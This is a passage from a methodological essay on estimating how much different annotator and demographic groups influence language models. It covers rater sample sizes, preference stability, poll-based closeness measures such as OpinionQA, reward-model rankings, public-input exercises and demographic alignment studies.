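The grid also makes preference gaps run in both directions at most levels of support. Among items that half of women favour, some will be more popular with men and others less. The analyst can then add the group intercept to the regression, as a marker for which group favours the first answer more. If the base model's leaning was the only source of the intercept, the coefficient should be near zero. If it isn't, something else is pushing the model towards one group's answers. The test is limited at the ends of the scale, because an answer that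 nearly all women favour can't be much more popular with men, and one that almost no women favour can't be much less popular. Covering both directions there requires items with small gaps, such as 90 percent of women and 95 percent of men, and too many of these would push the correlation back up.

A language model can do a first screening so that people don't have to rate thousands of candidates to find a few hundred good ones. For a study of chatbots that remember their users, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a model to examine 100 pairs of answers per participant and kept the 15 pairs with the most substantial relevant differences for people to judge. The screening model must not be the one under study. If the trained model's answers help determine which items enter the sample, the selection depends on the outcome and the slopes can be biased. *Ask Which, Not How Good* similarly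 screens its items with a judge that is not among the nine it evaluates.

Designed items have their own drawbacks. A group's weight can differ from topic to topic, and if the items for hard-to-fill combinations come from only a few topics, the estimate describes only those topics. Designed items may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case they test how the model generalises. Researchers should report weights by topic and have the groups rate a random sample of ordinary prompts to find out how often they disagree in normal use.

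### Small samples of raters

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, describe three to five raters per item as common practice. That is far too few for measuring a preference gap. Suppose two groups have identical, evenly split opinions and each supplies five raters. The standard deviation of the measured gap between them is

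$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5}} \approx 0.32$$

or 32 points. With five raters, the smallest possible gap above zero is 20 points, so any item on which the two groups' counts differ will pass a 10-point threshold. This happens 75 percent of the time. With 20 raters per group, 43 percent of such items still pass, and with 100 raters about 14 percent do. Getting the figure down to 5 percent takes roughly 190 raters per group.

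On items that pass by luck, one group's measured support is usually too high and the other's too low, so the groups appear to have opposite preferences. The model's answers do not reflect this apparent disagreement, so both slopes shrink. Even where the groups do differ, the measured gap overstates the true one. If true gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points, an item with five raters per group and a measured gap of 40 points has an expected true gap of only about 4 points.

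The remedy is to choose the contested items with one half of each group's raters and estimate support with the other half. Luck in the first half then doesn't bias the second half's estimate of the gaps between groups. The analyst should divide the raters and not the individual ratings, because one person's habits affect every item that person judges. Repeating the random division many times and averaging the results makes the estimate depend less on any single split. With five raters per group, the halves would be too small to be much use, but 20 per group would put ten in each half. For 400 items and two groups, that means 16,000 judgments.

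A fixed budget can go toward more items or more raters per item. Pandita and colleagues simulated distinguishing a perfect imitation of the raters from a copy with 30 percent of its responses scrambled. On two datasets about safety and offensiveness, measures that use the full spread of ratings could distinguish them with 1,000 ratings in total, usually 40 to 100 per item. That leaves only 10 to 25 items, far too few for the joint regression, which estimates the weights from differences between items. A study of group weights needs enough items and enough raters per item, and extra items cannot make up for very noisy measures of support.

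The uncertainty also depends on who rated what. In a dataset where the same 123 people judged all 350 conversations, Pandita and colleagues got a p-value of 0.045 for a difference in accuracy when they kept track of raters across items, but a misleading 0.019 when they drew raters afresh for each item. Analysts can avoid this error when computing intervals for the joint regression by resampling whole raters as well as items.

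### When one group's ratings are noisier

Raters from small groups are harder to recruit, so those groups often have fewer ratings per item, which makes their support figures noisier. Stimson's objection about unevenly accurate polls applies in those cases.

Suppose groups A and B have equal weight in a trained model, and their true support varies across items with a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.8. If 20 raters from A and five from B judge each item, the regression gives A an estimated weight of 73 percent and B 27 percent, however many items the study has. Noise weakens the link between B's measured support and the model's answers, so the regression attributes part of B's effect to A, whose support is similar and measured more accurately. Choosing items on which the groups' support is uncorrelated would reduce the error, giving A an estimated weight of 62 percent.

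One fix is to discard ratings until both groups have the same number per item. Occhipinti and colleagues did this when measuring proximity, keeping one random rating per group and item and averaging over 20 draws, and many of the differences between groups shrank. In the joint regression, matching removes the larger group's advantage but pulls all estimates towards equal weights. With a correlation of 0.8, a group with all the weight would seem to have 63 percent of it if there were five raters per group, and 75 percent if there were 20.

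A better correction uses the two halves again. The analyst predicts each group's support figures in the second half from both groups' figures in the first half, then uses these predictions in the regression instead of the raw figures. Economists call this instrumental variables. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, the estimates approach the true weights as the number of items grows, although the intervals are wider. The correction does not remove errors that both halves share, such as the effect of a slanted instruction.

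Noise also makes the groups look more different than they are. With five raters per group, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.39, and a researcher might wrongly believe that the items separate the groups well. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes the same effect among five evaluators who each saw a text only two or three times. It treats their measured agreement as a lower bound, since sparse data reduce agreement between rankings whatever people really think.

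Researchers can also try to collect better data on the smaller group. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, use a language model to estimate each group's average rating, correct the estimate with human ratings, and collect more of those human ratings from the groups the model predicts worst. For politeness, the model was worst at predicting annotators aged 50 and over. The average number of ratings from this group rose from 9.2 to 12.2, and the error in its estimate fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. The average error across all age groups rose slightly, from 6.4 to 7.1, because the other groups had fewer ratings. That trade-off may be worthwhile when comparing two groups' weights, since a poor measure of either group makes both slopes unreliable. But the model that fills in for human raters must be different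 from the one under study, or its answers would appear on both sides of the equation.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) takes another approach to the shortage of minority ratings. It uses everyone's ratings to learn which features of an answer matter to people, and the minority's ratings only to estimate how much weight that group gives each feature. This can make a small group's reward model much more reliable. But using the majority's ratings can also make the two groups' estimated preferences more alike, which makes it harder to separate their influence on the trained model.

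### Whether ratings express stable preferences

Estimating a group's weight assumes that the group has a preference for the model to follow. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people answer questions they have no opinion on, then give a different answer months later. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour among people who rate language models. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

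Such extremes are rare, but smaller inconsistencies are not. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, when the same person rated two equivalent prompts, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which a person had given an identical exchange clearly different scores, and judged that the person had no real preference in 57 percent of them. That figure applies only to the inconsistent cases and depends on the researchers' own reading of each one.

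Limited evidence suggests that people are inconsistent even when comparing two answers, which should be easier than scoring them out of 100. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of cases. The figure was 74 percent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better, but with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

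Suppose a rater expresses a stable preference with probability $q$ and otherwise tosses a coin. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then $(1+q^2)/2$, which equals 68 percent when $q$ is 0.6. Under this simple model, two in five of the judgments were coin tosses.

Wu tested stability more directly, by secretly switching people's choices. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 percent of these switches, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. This suggests that many of their preferences were weak, but it doesn't prove that they had none when they chose, since people may forget which of two similar texts they picked.

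The regression measures the weight of each group's recorded ratings, which include any random answers. If researchers know how consistent each group's ratings are, they can estimate the weight of its real preferences by multiplying its slope by its $q$. Suppose two groups' ratings have equal weight, but one group is as consistent as the people who called an answer much better ($q = 0.69$) and the other is as consistent as those who called it slightly better ($q = 0.41$). The first group's real preferences would then have 63 percent of the weight. This conversion assumes that the raters in the study are as consistent as those who supplied the training data.

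Inconsistency can skew ratings in one direction as well as add random noise. In the harmfulness data, annotators who were less consistent than the median rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. If one group contained more of these annotators, it would look more permissive than its members' settled views. Demographic traits barely predicted inconsistency in that data, but they may predict it better in other datasets.

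A researcher can check for these problems by asking raters from both groups to judge a small sample of items again after a few days, with some prompts reworded and the answers in the opposite order. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks miss important differences in how raters interpret the criteria. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both will pass. Detecting these differences requires interviews with raters or statistical tests of whether the groups use the same criteria.

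### Matching the legislative problems with remedies

No choice of items or raters can fully separate the annotators' influence on a model from other influences. Developers also write guidelines, select example answers, and use other models' judgments as feedback. If any of these happens to favour the answers that men prefer, the regression will attribute the effect to male annotators, just as Gilens's data could not distinguish the influence of affluent citizens from that of a political environment that suited them.

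An outsider usually recruits new raters, and the women in that sample may differ from the women the developer hired. The slope for women then measures how far the model's answers follow the preferences of women like those in the sample, with men's support held constant. It measures the influence of the developer's female annotators only if the two sets of women have similar preferences.

| Problem in research on legislatures | Counterpart in a language model | Remedy |
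|---|---|---|
| Income groups want mostly the same policies | Annotator groups prefer mostly the same answers | Enter both groups together, and choose items on which their support is nearly uncorrelated |
| Policies that the affluent favour more are likelier to pass at equal levels of support | The base model already leans towards one group's answers | Include the base model's log-odds, and test for a remaining group intercept |
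| Most proposals fail, so it is easier to win by opposing change | A group wins whenever training leaves a favourable base model unchanged | Measure the change from the base model, and choose the "first" answer at random |
| The disagreement subset has too many policies of one kind | Gaps run mostly in one direction | Fill every combination of the two groups' support as evenly as possible |
| Polls contain sampling error | A few raters per item create false gaps | Choose items with half of the raters and estimate with the other half |
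| Polls measure some groups less accurately | Smaller or less careful groups have noisier ratings | Collect more ratings from them, and use one half of the raters to correct the other |
| Question wording moves every group's answers together | Answer order, length and instructions affect all raters | Show both orders, reword a sample of items, and report results with and without length |
| Respondents give opinions they do not hold | Raters choose between answers without a stable preference | Repeat a sample of judgments after a few days |
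| Interest groups, politicians and the very rich are missing from the data | Developers' guidelines and feedback from other models are missing from the ratings | Compare versions from just before and after preference training, or retrain with different raters |
| Pollsters decide which policies enter the data | Researchers decide which prompts enter the study | Add a random sample of ordinary prompts, and report weights by topic |

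## Comparing models with opinion polls

Opinion polls already record many groups' answers to questions that often divide them, which saves outsiders from collecting much of this data from new raters. Researchers have therefore asked language models poll questions and measured which groups' answers the models' answers most resemble. Resemblance alone cannot show whose judgments shaped a model, and this measure can make some groups look close to almost any model.

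### The distance measure and OpinionQA

The standard measure comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center and called the collection OpinionQA. For each question, they worked out how 60 demographic groups had divided between the options. They then showed the question to a language model, read off the probability of each option's letter, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. The closeness of model $m$ to group $G$ is

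$$C(m,G) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_m(q),\,D_G(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

$Q$ is the set of questions, $D_m(q)$ and $D_G(q)$ are the model's and the group's distributions of answers to question $q$, and $N_q$ is the number of options, excluding refusals. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. The largest possible distance is $N_q - 1$, so closeness runs from 0 to 1.

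Suppose 40 percent of a group answer "a great deal", 30 percent "a fair amount", 20 percent "not much" and 10 percent "not at all". A model with the reverse distribution scores 0.67, and so does a model that always gives the group's most common answer. A model that gives every option a 25 percent chance scores higher, at 0.83, even though it favours no option.

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, which was trained only on internet text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also trained on human feedback.

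| Group | Closeness of davinci | Closeness of text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every income and ideological group, but the distance grew less for liberals and high earners. Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, which is true of how the groups rank by closeness to the model. text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, and it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time. No group of people is so unanimous, and the pattern resembles the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe.

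*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) also compares models with survey respondents, using ten newer models and individual respondents in Europe. On the questions that every model answered, the models' average closeness to respondents ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, but the groups that scored above or below a model's average were similar across models. These scores are not comparable with OpinionQA's because they measure the distance between one person's answer and the model's.

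Much other recent work uses polls for a different purpose. *Necessary for What?* (2026) has GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 simulate individual respondents to a Pew poll about economic inequality. A model that did this perfectly would know what each group thinks, but that knowledge is weak evidence of whose views it gives to a user who hasn't mentioned a group.

Models' opinions can also depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions, as several studies cited in *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared models with people using the World Values Survey in six countries. The match was best when the models reasoned before answering and the researchers sampled many answers, but the models' answers to different questions fitted together more neatly than people's do. A model can match a population on each question and still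 combine the answers in ways that few real people do, so a measure that scores each question separately overstates how closely the model matches the population.

### Seven reward models

Reward models write no answers, so *Reward Model Perspectives* gives each one a poll question with each of its options in turn as the answer. The study then converts the scores into a distribution:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

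Here $r(q,c)$ is the score of option $c$ as an answer to question $q$, and the sum runs over all the options. The rest of the calculation follows Santurkar and colleagues, with 493 OpinionQA questions, 60 groups and seven openly available reward models, all run in 2024.

Overall closeness depended mostly on the reward model and much less on the group. The study gives exact figures for a second dataset, PRISM, which contains people's feedback on conversations with language models. Closeness to PRISM respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for a reward model called Beaver to 0.930 for one built on Pythia, but these figures use a different distance measure.

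Some of that range may come from the scale of the scores rather than their content. If a reward model gives four options scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the formula produces probabilities between 21 and 29 percent. If another model gives them scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities run from 3 to 64 percent. Both models rank the options identically, but the second model's preferences appear much stronger.

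The order of the groups was much steadier across reward models. On OpinionQA, the rankings of the 60 groups by closeness had a mean correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The reward models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and those who did not identify as Democrats, Republicans or independents also ranked high. People with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked low.

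Agreement varied a good deal by trait:

| Trait | Mean correlation between reward models' rankings |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Gender | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

The average of 0.43 for gender is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. With only two groups, any two reward models either agree completely (1) or disagree completely (−1). An average of 0.43 across the 21 pairs of seven models means that six models were closer to one gender and the seventh to the other. If a coin toss had decided which gender each model was closer to, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight. For citizenship, the split was five to two.

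The seven reward models are not entirely independent, since three come from the same project, OpenAssistant. On PRISM the correlations were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the trait. Still, for income, party and age on OpinionQA, models from different developers ranked the groups in much the same order. This might be because they learned from similar annotators or internet text, or because the measure itself favours certain groups.

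### Groups that look close to any undecided model

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives strong evidence for the last explanation. The researchers asked 43 language models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models tended to choose the option labeled A. To remove this bias, the researchers asked each question with the options in many different orders and averaged the answers.

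After this correction, models without fine-tuning gave every option about the same probability on every question. For example, most Americans answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year, but these models were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". Fine-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the American population, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

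Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test on OpinionQA's own polls, so it is not confined to questions that make little sense for a language model, such as those about a person's sex or health insurance. Every model they tried was closer to an even split than to any of the 60 groups, and the groups whose answers were most evenly spread looked closest to the models. Within their categories, these were people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to models trained only on text. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found all models represented poorly, were furthest from an even split within their categories.

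A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. On two yes-or-no questions, group P is split almost evenly (45 and 55 percent say yes), while most of group Q says yes to the first and no to the second (80 and 20 percent say yes).

| Model's chance of saying yes to each question | Closeness to P | Closeness to Q |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.65 | 1.00 |
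| 99% and 1% | 0.46 | 0.81 |

The model in the second row sides with Q on both questions, but the measure puts it closer to P. One correction is to subtract from each group's score the closeness that an evenly split model would have to that group. The second model then scores −0.10 for P and +0.10 for Q, which correctly shows that it leans toward Q.

The correction does not work for models that are nearly certain of every answer, which have the opposite problem. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 80 percent of another say yes, and the model says yes 99 percent of the time. The model is closer to the second group (0.81 against 0.61) only because that group is more united, and subtracting an evenly split model's closeness to each group widens the difference. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports a result for GPT-3.5-Turbo that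 fits this pattern. The distance between the model and people was larger on questions where people's answers were more spread out. The person-by-person score in the European study may have the same bias. A model that gives a single answer on a five-point scale can't score above 0.70 with a group spread evenly over the scale, even if its answer is the group's average.

This could explain part of the shift in text-davinci-003. People with low incomes are the most evenly divided income group, so a model that stops hedging and gives popular answers should become relatively closer to richer people, even if nobody's judgments favoured them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the reported shift could be an artefact, but they left OpenAI's models out of their test on the opinion polls because of the cost. Santurkar and colleagues also report that their results held when they changed the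 order of the options. The ideological part of the shift is harder to dismiss than the income part, because near-unanimous approval of Biden puts the model on one side of a partisan question, whichever group is more united.

### Does the artefact explain the reward models' ordering?

The artefact would explain the most striking result, that reward models with different training ranked the groups alike. If several reward models score the answers to most poll questions about equally, each will rank the groups by how evenly the groups' answers are spread, and the rankings will match no matter who the annotators were. The order of the groups also partly fits this explanation. People with low incomes ranked high and people with extreme political views ranked low, as the artefact predicts, and the reward models' rankings agreed most on income.

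The match is incomplete, though. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not name Southerners or people with little formal education among the most evenly divided groups. They also tested language models rather than reward models, whose scores can be far enough apart to produce confident answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* doesn't compare its results with an even split, so the ordering may reflect the artefact, real leanings or both.

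A researcher could check for the artefact without new data by inventing a reward model that gives every option the same score, ranking the 60 groups by their closeness to it, and correlating that ranking with the rankings from the seven real models. A correlation well above 0.67 would suggest that the artefact produces most of the shared ordering. The researcher could also multiply each real model's scores by two or by ten and see whether the groups change places. Multiplying the scores doesn't change how the model ranks the options, so any change in the groups' order must come from the scale.

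Until someone does this, the 0.67 is weak evidence that reward models favour particular groups, and even weaker evidence about their annotators. *Reward Model Perspectives* treats the stable ordering of groups as the important result because, it argues, preference training depends only on how a reward model ranks answers. But penalised training also depends on how much higher one answer scores than another, and ranking groups by their closeness to the reward model differs from ranking answers.

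### How the average hides contested questions

If two groups answer a question in nearly the same way, any model is nearly the same distance from both on that question. The difference between the groups' overall scores therefore comes from the questions they disagree on, and including the other questions in the average makes it smaller.

In a poll of 100 yes-or-no questions, two groups might differ by 30 points on ten questions and agree exactly on the other 90. If a model matches the first group on all ten, its closeness score for that group is only 0.03 higher than its score for the second. If it matches the first group on five of the ten and the second on the other five, the two scores are identical. In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003's scores for the richest and poorest income groups differ by 0.016. That gap could come from a slight lean toward one group on most questions or a strong lean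 on a few.

The group whose opinions are closest to a model's can change with the topic. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 topics and checked how often the group closest to a model on a topic was also its closest group overall. For text-davinci-003, this was true 57.5 percent of the time, averaged over traits such as income and religion. The model was closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on questions about religion.

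Dropping the uncontested questions would bring back the problems that Enns found in research on legislatures. A joint regression could use all of Pew's questions, but Pew didn't choose them to separate any two groups, so the estimates would probably be imprecise.

### What developers disclose about annotators

An outsider would have to know who the annotators were to tell whether the groups that a deployed model resembles had any part in its training. In 2022, OpenAI published the demographics of InstructGPT's annotators. Most were young, most had a college degree, many were Southeast Asian or white, and almost none were over 65.

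Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's fine-tuned models were closest to similar groups and distant from people over 65. They warned against inferring the annotators' backgrounds from this, since OpenAI had not disclosed the data or annotators behind the models it sold. Caution is also warranted because the models trained only on text were far from people over 65 too, and a lack of older annotators cannot explain the answers of models that had no annotators.

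Later disclosures are less detailed. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed three years of public documents on six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Developers mostly explained what kind of judgments they collected, such as comparisons between two answers, but said little about how they chose and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. Xu and colleagues, citing this audit, write that reporting on annotators' backgrounds and training practically stopped after 2022.

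An outsider who studies a commercial model usually doesn't know what share of the ratings came from women, Americans or any other group, and so can't calculate the weight that pooled training should have given each group. Public datasets solve only part of this problem. According to Xu and colleagues, the major ones either have a single annotator per item or merge several judgments into one label. HelpSteer2 is an exception, because its developers later released the individual ratings.

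### What public-input exercises measured

Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot or propose their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Anthropic then trained a model to follow the resulting rules (Anthropic, *Collective Constitutional AI*), so the participants influenced the model without rating any of its answers.

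OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came closer to annotation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. OpenAI also had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some of its rules as a result.

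The 80 percent figure measures how well the rules, as one model applies them, match the participants' preferences, not how GPT-5 answers users. It is also an average over all participants, so it would still be 80 percent if a quarter of them agreed with the ranker half the time and the rest agreed 90 percent of the time. OpenAI left disagreement among the participants to future research. The sample was also limited, since everyone had to read English and about a third lived in the United States.

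In *CoVal*, a follow-up from January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues examined why people preferred the answers they did. They published about 15,000 criteria, many written by participants, for judging answers to 986 prompts. People rated each criterion from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this). The criteria sometimes conflict. Under one criterion for a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the answer should contain no moral or religious commentary, while under another it should include the relevant Islamic context.

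Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score five models from the GPT-5 family. All scored above 50 percent, reasoning models scored higher than their chat counterparts, and a version that complied more readily with harmful requests scored lowest. But the scoring gives less weight to criteria that divide people. A criterion's weight is proportional to its mean rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If half the raters give a criterion 8 and the other half give it −8, the mean is zero and the criterion doesn't affect the score. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

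As a check on the scores, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75 percent of pairs. The full dataset keeps the conflicting ratings, so it would be useful for studying differences between groups if researchers could link the ratings to the participants' backgrounds.

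The largest recent survey, by Anthropic (2026), polled nearly 52,000 Americans. In its main findings, 48 percent put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64 percent feared that AI would lead to job losses. Such answers may guide a company's priorities, but they don't show which of two model replies a group would prefer.

### Written rules and AI-generated feedback

Developers now use written rules as well as annotators to shape model behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving set of values and explicit rules for how the company intends its models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its model.

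Developers can use stated objectives to train a model without human raters. In the method Chalkidis describes, a developer prompts a model to answer in line with the objectives, then trains on the contrast between those answers and unfiltered ones. The people who wrote the objectives therefore influence many comparisons that annotators would once have made. Chalkidis found that developers relied increasingly on this machine-made feedback and often left unclear who had decided on the objectives.

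Comparing models with polls cannot separate the influence of a written rule from that of annotators. Suppose two base models are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, and the odds of "yes" are then tripled by annotators' ratings in one model and by a written rule in the other. Both trained models say yes 75 percent of the time, so for any group in the country, the distance measure is the same for both models.

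A rule can also create the uniform-answer artefact. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should be objective and present views from across the spectrum of opinion. If a model trained on such a rule splits its answers evenly when a poll forces it to choose, it will appear close to evenly divided groups, although neither the people who wrote the rule nor the annotators favoured those groups.

Annotators' ratings and written rules are not fully separate influences. OpenAI points out that the model it used to apply the Spec had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. A rule such as "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can support several different rankings of the same four answers. When a model like this supplies the feedback for training the next one, earlier annotators keep some influence over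 the result even if the developer hires no new ones. To measure this influence, the developer would have to change the ratings and the rules separately, retraining each time.

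## Comparing models with annotators' ratings of the same items

Annotators read and judge texts, which is different from answering poll questions about politics. Several teams have therefore used datasets in which people of known gender, age and ethnicity rated the same comments, emails or chatbot conversations. The researchers have a model rate those texts too, then check which group's ratings are closest to the model's. This is more like preference training than a poll is, but it still measures how closely the model matches each group, not how much each group influenced it. It can also make a small group look distant from a model for reasons unrelated to that group's opinions.

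These studies use "closest" in two ways. Some teams measure the average distance between the model's ratings and a group's. Others measure correlation, which reflects how consistently the two sets of ratings rise and fall together and ignores any constant gap between them. Two teams can therefore study the same model and reach different answers about which group it is closest to, without either making a mistake.

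### Conflicting early results

Much of this work uses POPQUORN, a 2023 dataset of 45,000 ratings by 1,484 Americans, who judged, among other things, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* reports how far nine models' ratings were from each group's average. The models were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters on both tasks. Seven of the nine were closer to women than to men on politeness, and within the GPT and Tulu 2 families this gap was wider for larger models. Only one model was clearly closer to one gender on offensiveness.

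Other studies, summarised by Alipour, Sen and colleagues in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024), had different results. Schäfer and colleagues, who also used POPQUORN, found that models were closer to White than to Black raters but no closer to women than to men. Santy and colleagues collected their own hate-speech ratings for the NLPositionality project and found that GPT-4 matched Asian Americans best. Movva, Koh and Pierson compared GPT-4 with the raters of DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people judged for safety. They found no clear difference in how well it matched each group and concluded that the dataset was too small to distinguish between groups.

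These teams used different texts, models and measures, so it is less surprising that their results conflict. The two POPQUORN studies agree, but both use ratings from the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

### One analysis on five datasets

Alipour and colleagues ran the same analysis on five datasets of offensive language and hate speech, including POPQUORN and NLPositionality, with 219,359 ratings in all. They asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small commercial models, the same questions as the human raters. Both models rated the items about as well as people do. The correlation between their ratings and the overall human average ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and in three datasets they tracked the other raters better than a typical individual did.

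To compare groups, Alipour and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each text and computed

$$\Delta r = r(M, A) - r(M, B)$$

where $M$ stands for the model's ratings and $A$ and $B$ for the two groups' averages. The two correlations are not independent, since the model's ratings enter both, so the team used Steiger's Z-test, which allows for a shared variable, and corrected for the number of comparisons. They also resampled the ratings 1,000 times to get an interval for each difference.

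Only the difference between Black and White raters was clear and in the same direction in all five datasets. These are the figures for GPT-4o mini, with intervals for the Black correlation minus the White one:

| Dataset | Correlation with White raters | Correlation with Black raters | 95% interval, averaged ratings | 95% interval, majority ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.12 to −0.05 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
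| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | −0.09 to −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.02 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | −0.34 to −0.09 | −0.31 to −0.01 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | −0.29 to −0.19 | −0.19 to −0.03 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | −0.13 to −0.09 | −0.10 to −0.06 |

The last column uses each group's most common rating instead of its average, which makes the gap smaller and less certain. With these ratings, Gemini's interval for NLPositionality includes zero, and on Annotators with Attitudes its correlation with Black raters is slightly higher than with White raters (0.85 against 0.84).

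The other early findings were not replicated. Both models were closer to women's ratings in four datasets, but the difference was clear only in Measuring Hate Speech. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, they were clearly closer to men's ratings. In the NLPositionality data, GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.65 with Asian raters and 0.66 with White raters, so the earlier finding of a special match with Asian Americans did not recur.

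### How much of the gap comes from the number of raters

An average of six people's ratings measures a group's opinion better than one person's rating does, and any competent model will correlate more strongly with the better measure. In POPQUORN, each comment had about eight raters. White people made up 79 percent of the sample and Black people 13 percent, so each comment had about six White raters and, if it had any Black raters, one or two.

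If two raters from the same group correlate at $a$, the model's correlation with the average of $k$ raters is its correlation with the group's true opinion multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,a}{1+(k-1)\,a}}$$

With $a = 0.3$, the factor is 0.85 for six raters, 0.68 for two and 0.55 for one. Suppose a model was equally close to both groups' true opinions and correlated at 0.67 with six White raters. It would then correlate at 0.54 with two Black raters and at 0.43 with one. The observed correlation with Black raters was 0.42. On these assumptions, the difference in the number of raters explains between half and nearly all of the gap between 0.67 and 0.42.

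The results with majority ratings fit this explanation. A majority vote among six people discards information that their average keeps, but with a single rater the vote and the average are the same. When Alipour and colleagues switched from averages to majorities in POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's correlation with White raters fell from 0.67 to between 0.52 and 0.59, while its correlation with Black raters hardly changed.

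There is another reason to doubt that the whole gap reflects taste. Suppose the model followed only White raters, and everything else that affected its ratings was unrelated to either group. Its correlation with Black raters would then be 0.67 times the correlation between the two groups' opinions. For the result to be 0.42, the two groups' opinions would have to correlate at only 0.63, which seems low for people reading the same comments.

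Distances have the same weakness as correlations, because a noisy average lies further from any prediction. *Sociodemographic Prompting* mentions that the averages for Black and Asian raters varied more than those for White raters, which would happen if there were fewer Black and Asian raters.

### Confounds, and what only looks like one

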